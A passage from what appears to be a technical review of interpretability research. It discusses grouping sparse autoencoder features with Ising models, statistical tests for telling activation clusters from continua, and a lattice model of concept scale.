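To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features are active together. They set $s_i$ to 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if not, and fitted an Ising model, which gives each combination the probability

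$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big) .$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active on its own, and $J_{ij}$ for the direct tie between features $i$ and $j$. $J_{ij}$ is positive when the two features capture a manifold together and strongly negative when they capture separate parts of it, because one is then active only when the other is not.

For colours, days and temperature, grouping features by these ties worked much better than grouping them by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done. This makes sense, because features on opposite sides of a circle point in very different directions. But the comparison used only three features for each of three concepts. The method also found an unfamiliar manifold, for degrees of measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround,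 since features that respond to several things make the ties less clear.

### Telling clusters from continua

Variance explained is a poor test for clusters. If we split a single bell-shaped distribution at its mean, the two centroids explain $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance, although the boundary runs through the densest part of the data. A fair test compares how well the activations cluster with how well random points do, where the random points have the same mean and covariance but no clusters. Abrahao did this for the categories that k-means finds among token means. The separation for the random points was within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of the separation for the real ones, although earlier measurements had suggested that the real categories were hundreds of times better separated than shuffled ones.

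A small factor doesn't rule out clusters. Even two completely separate groups, packed tightly around −1 and 1, give a factor of only 1.57, because two centroids explain 100% of their variance and 64% of the variance of a bell-shaped distribution with the same variance. The random points also share the directions in which real clusters lie, so Abrahao treats the factor as a lower limit on the structure that the model has learned.

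Neighbour graphs come closer to testing for gaps. Suppose we link each of 700 activations to its $K$ nearest neighbours. If the activations are spaced evenly round a ring, $K=2$ connects them all. If they form seven tight clusters of 100, the clusters stay separate until $K$ reaches 100. The value of $K$ that Modell and colleagues needed to connect their graph is therefore some evidence of whether their activations have gaps.

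These tests cannot distinguish a gap in what the model can represent from a gap in the inputs. Activations for the seven weekday names will form seven groups even if the model could represent points in between. The test needs inputs that should fall between the groups, like the times of day in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. For colour, these could be "teal" and "turquoise". If their activations lie between those of "blue" and "green", a researcher can steer an early layer's activations to a point in that region and check whether the model then describes an intermediate colour. If steering there produces only "blue" or "green", that would suggest two states, even if the activations form a smooth curve.

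The answer may also depend on the scale. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) models possible inputs as points on a grid, occupies a random fraction of them, and joins occupied neighbours. Below a critical fraction, the occupied points form many separate clusters of very different sizes, while above it, one connected cluster contains most of them. Near the critical fraction, large clusters consist of smaller ones, which consist of still smaller ones, so no single number of regions is correct. Brill compares this with how SAE features split into more specific ones in larger SAEs. The model is highly simplified, and Brill notes that things may belong to real concepts only to some degree, which a grid of joined and unjoined points can't represent.
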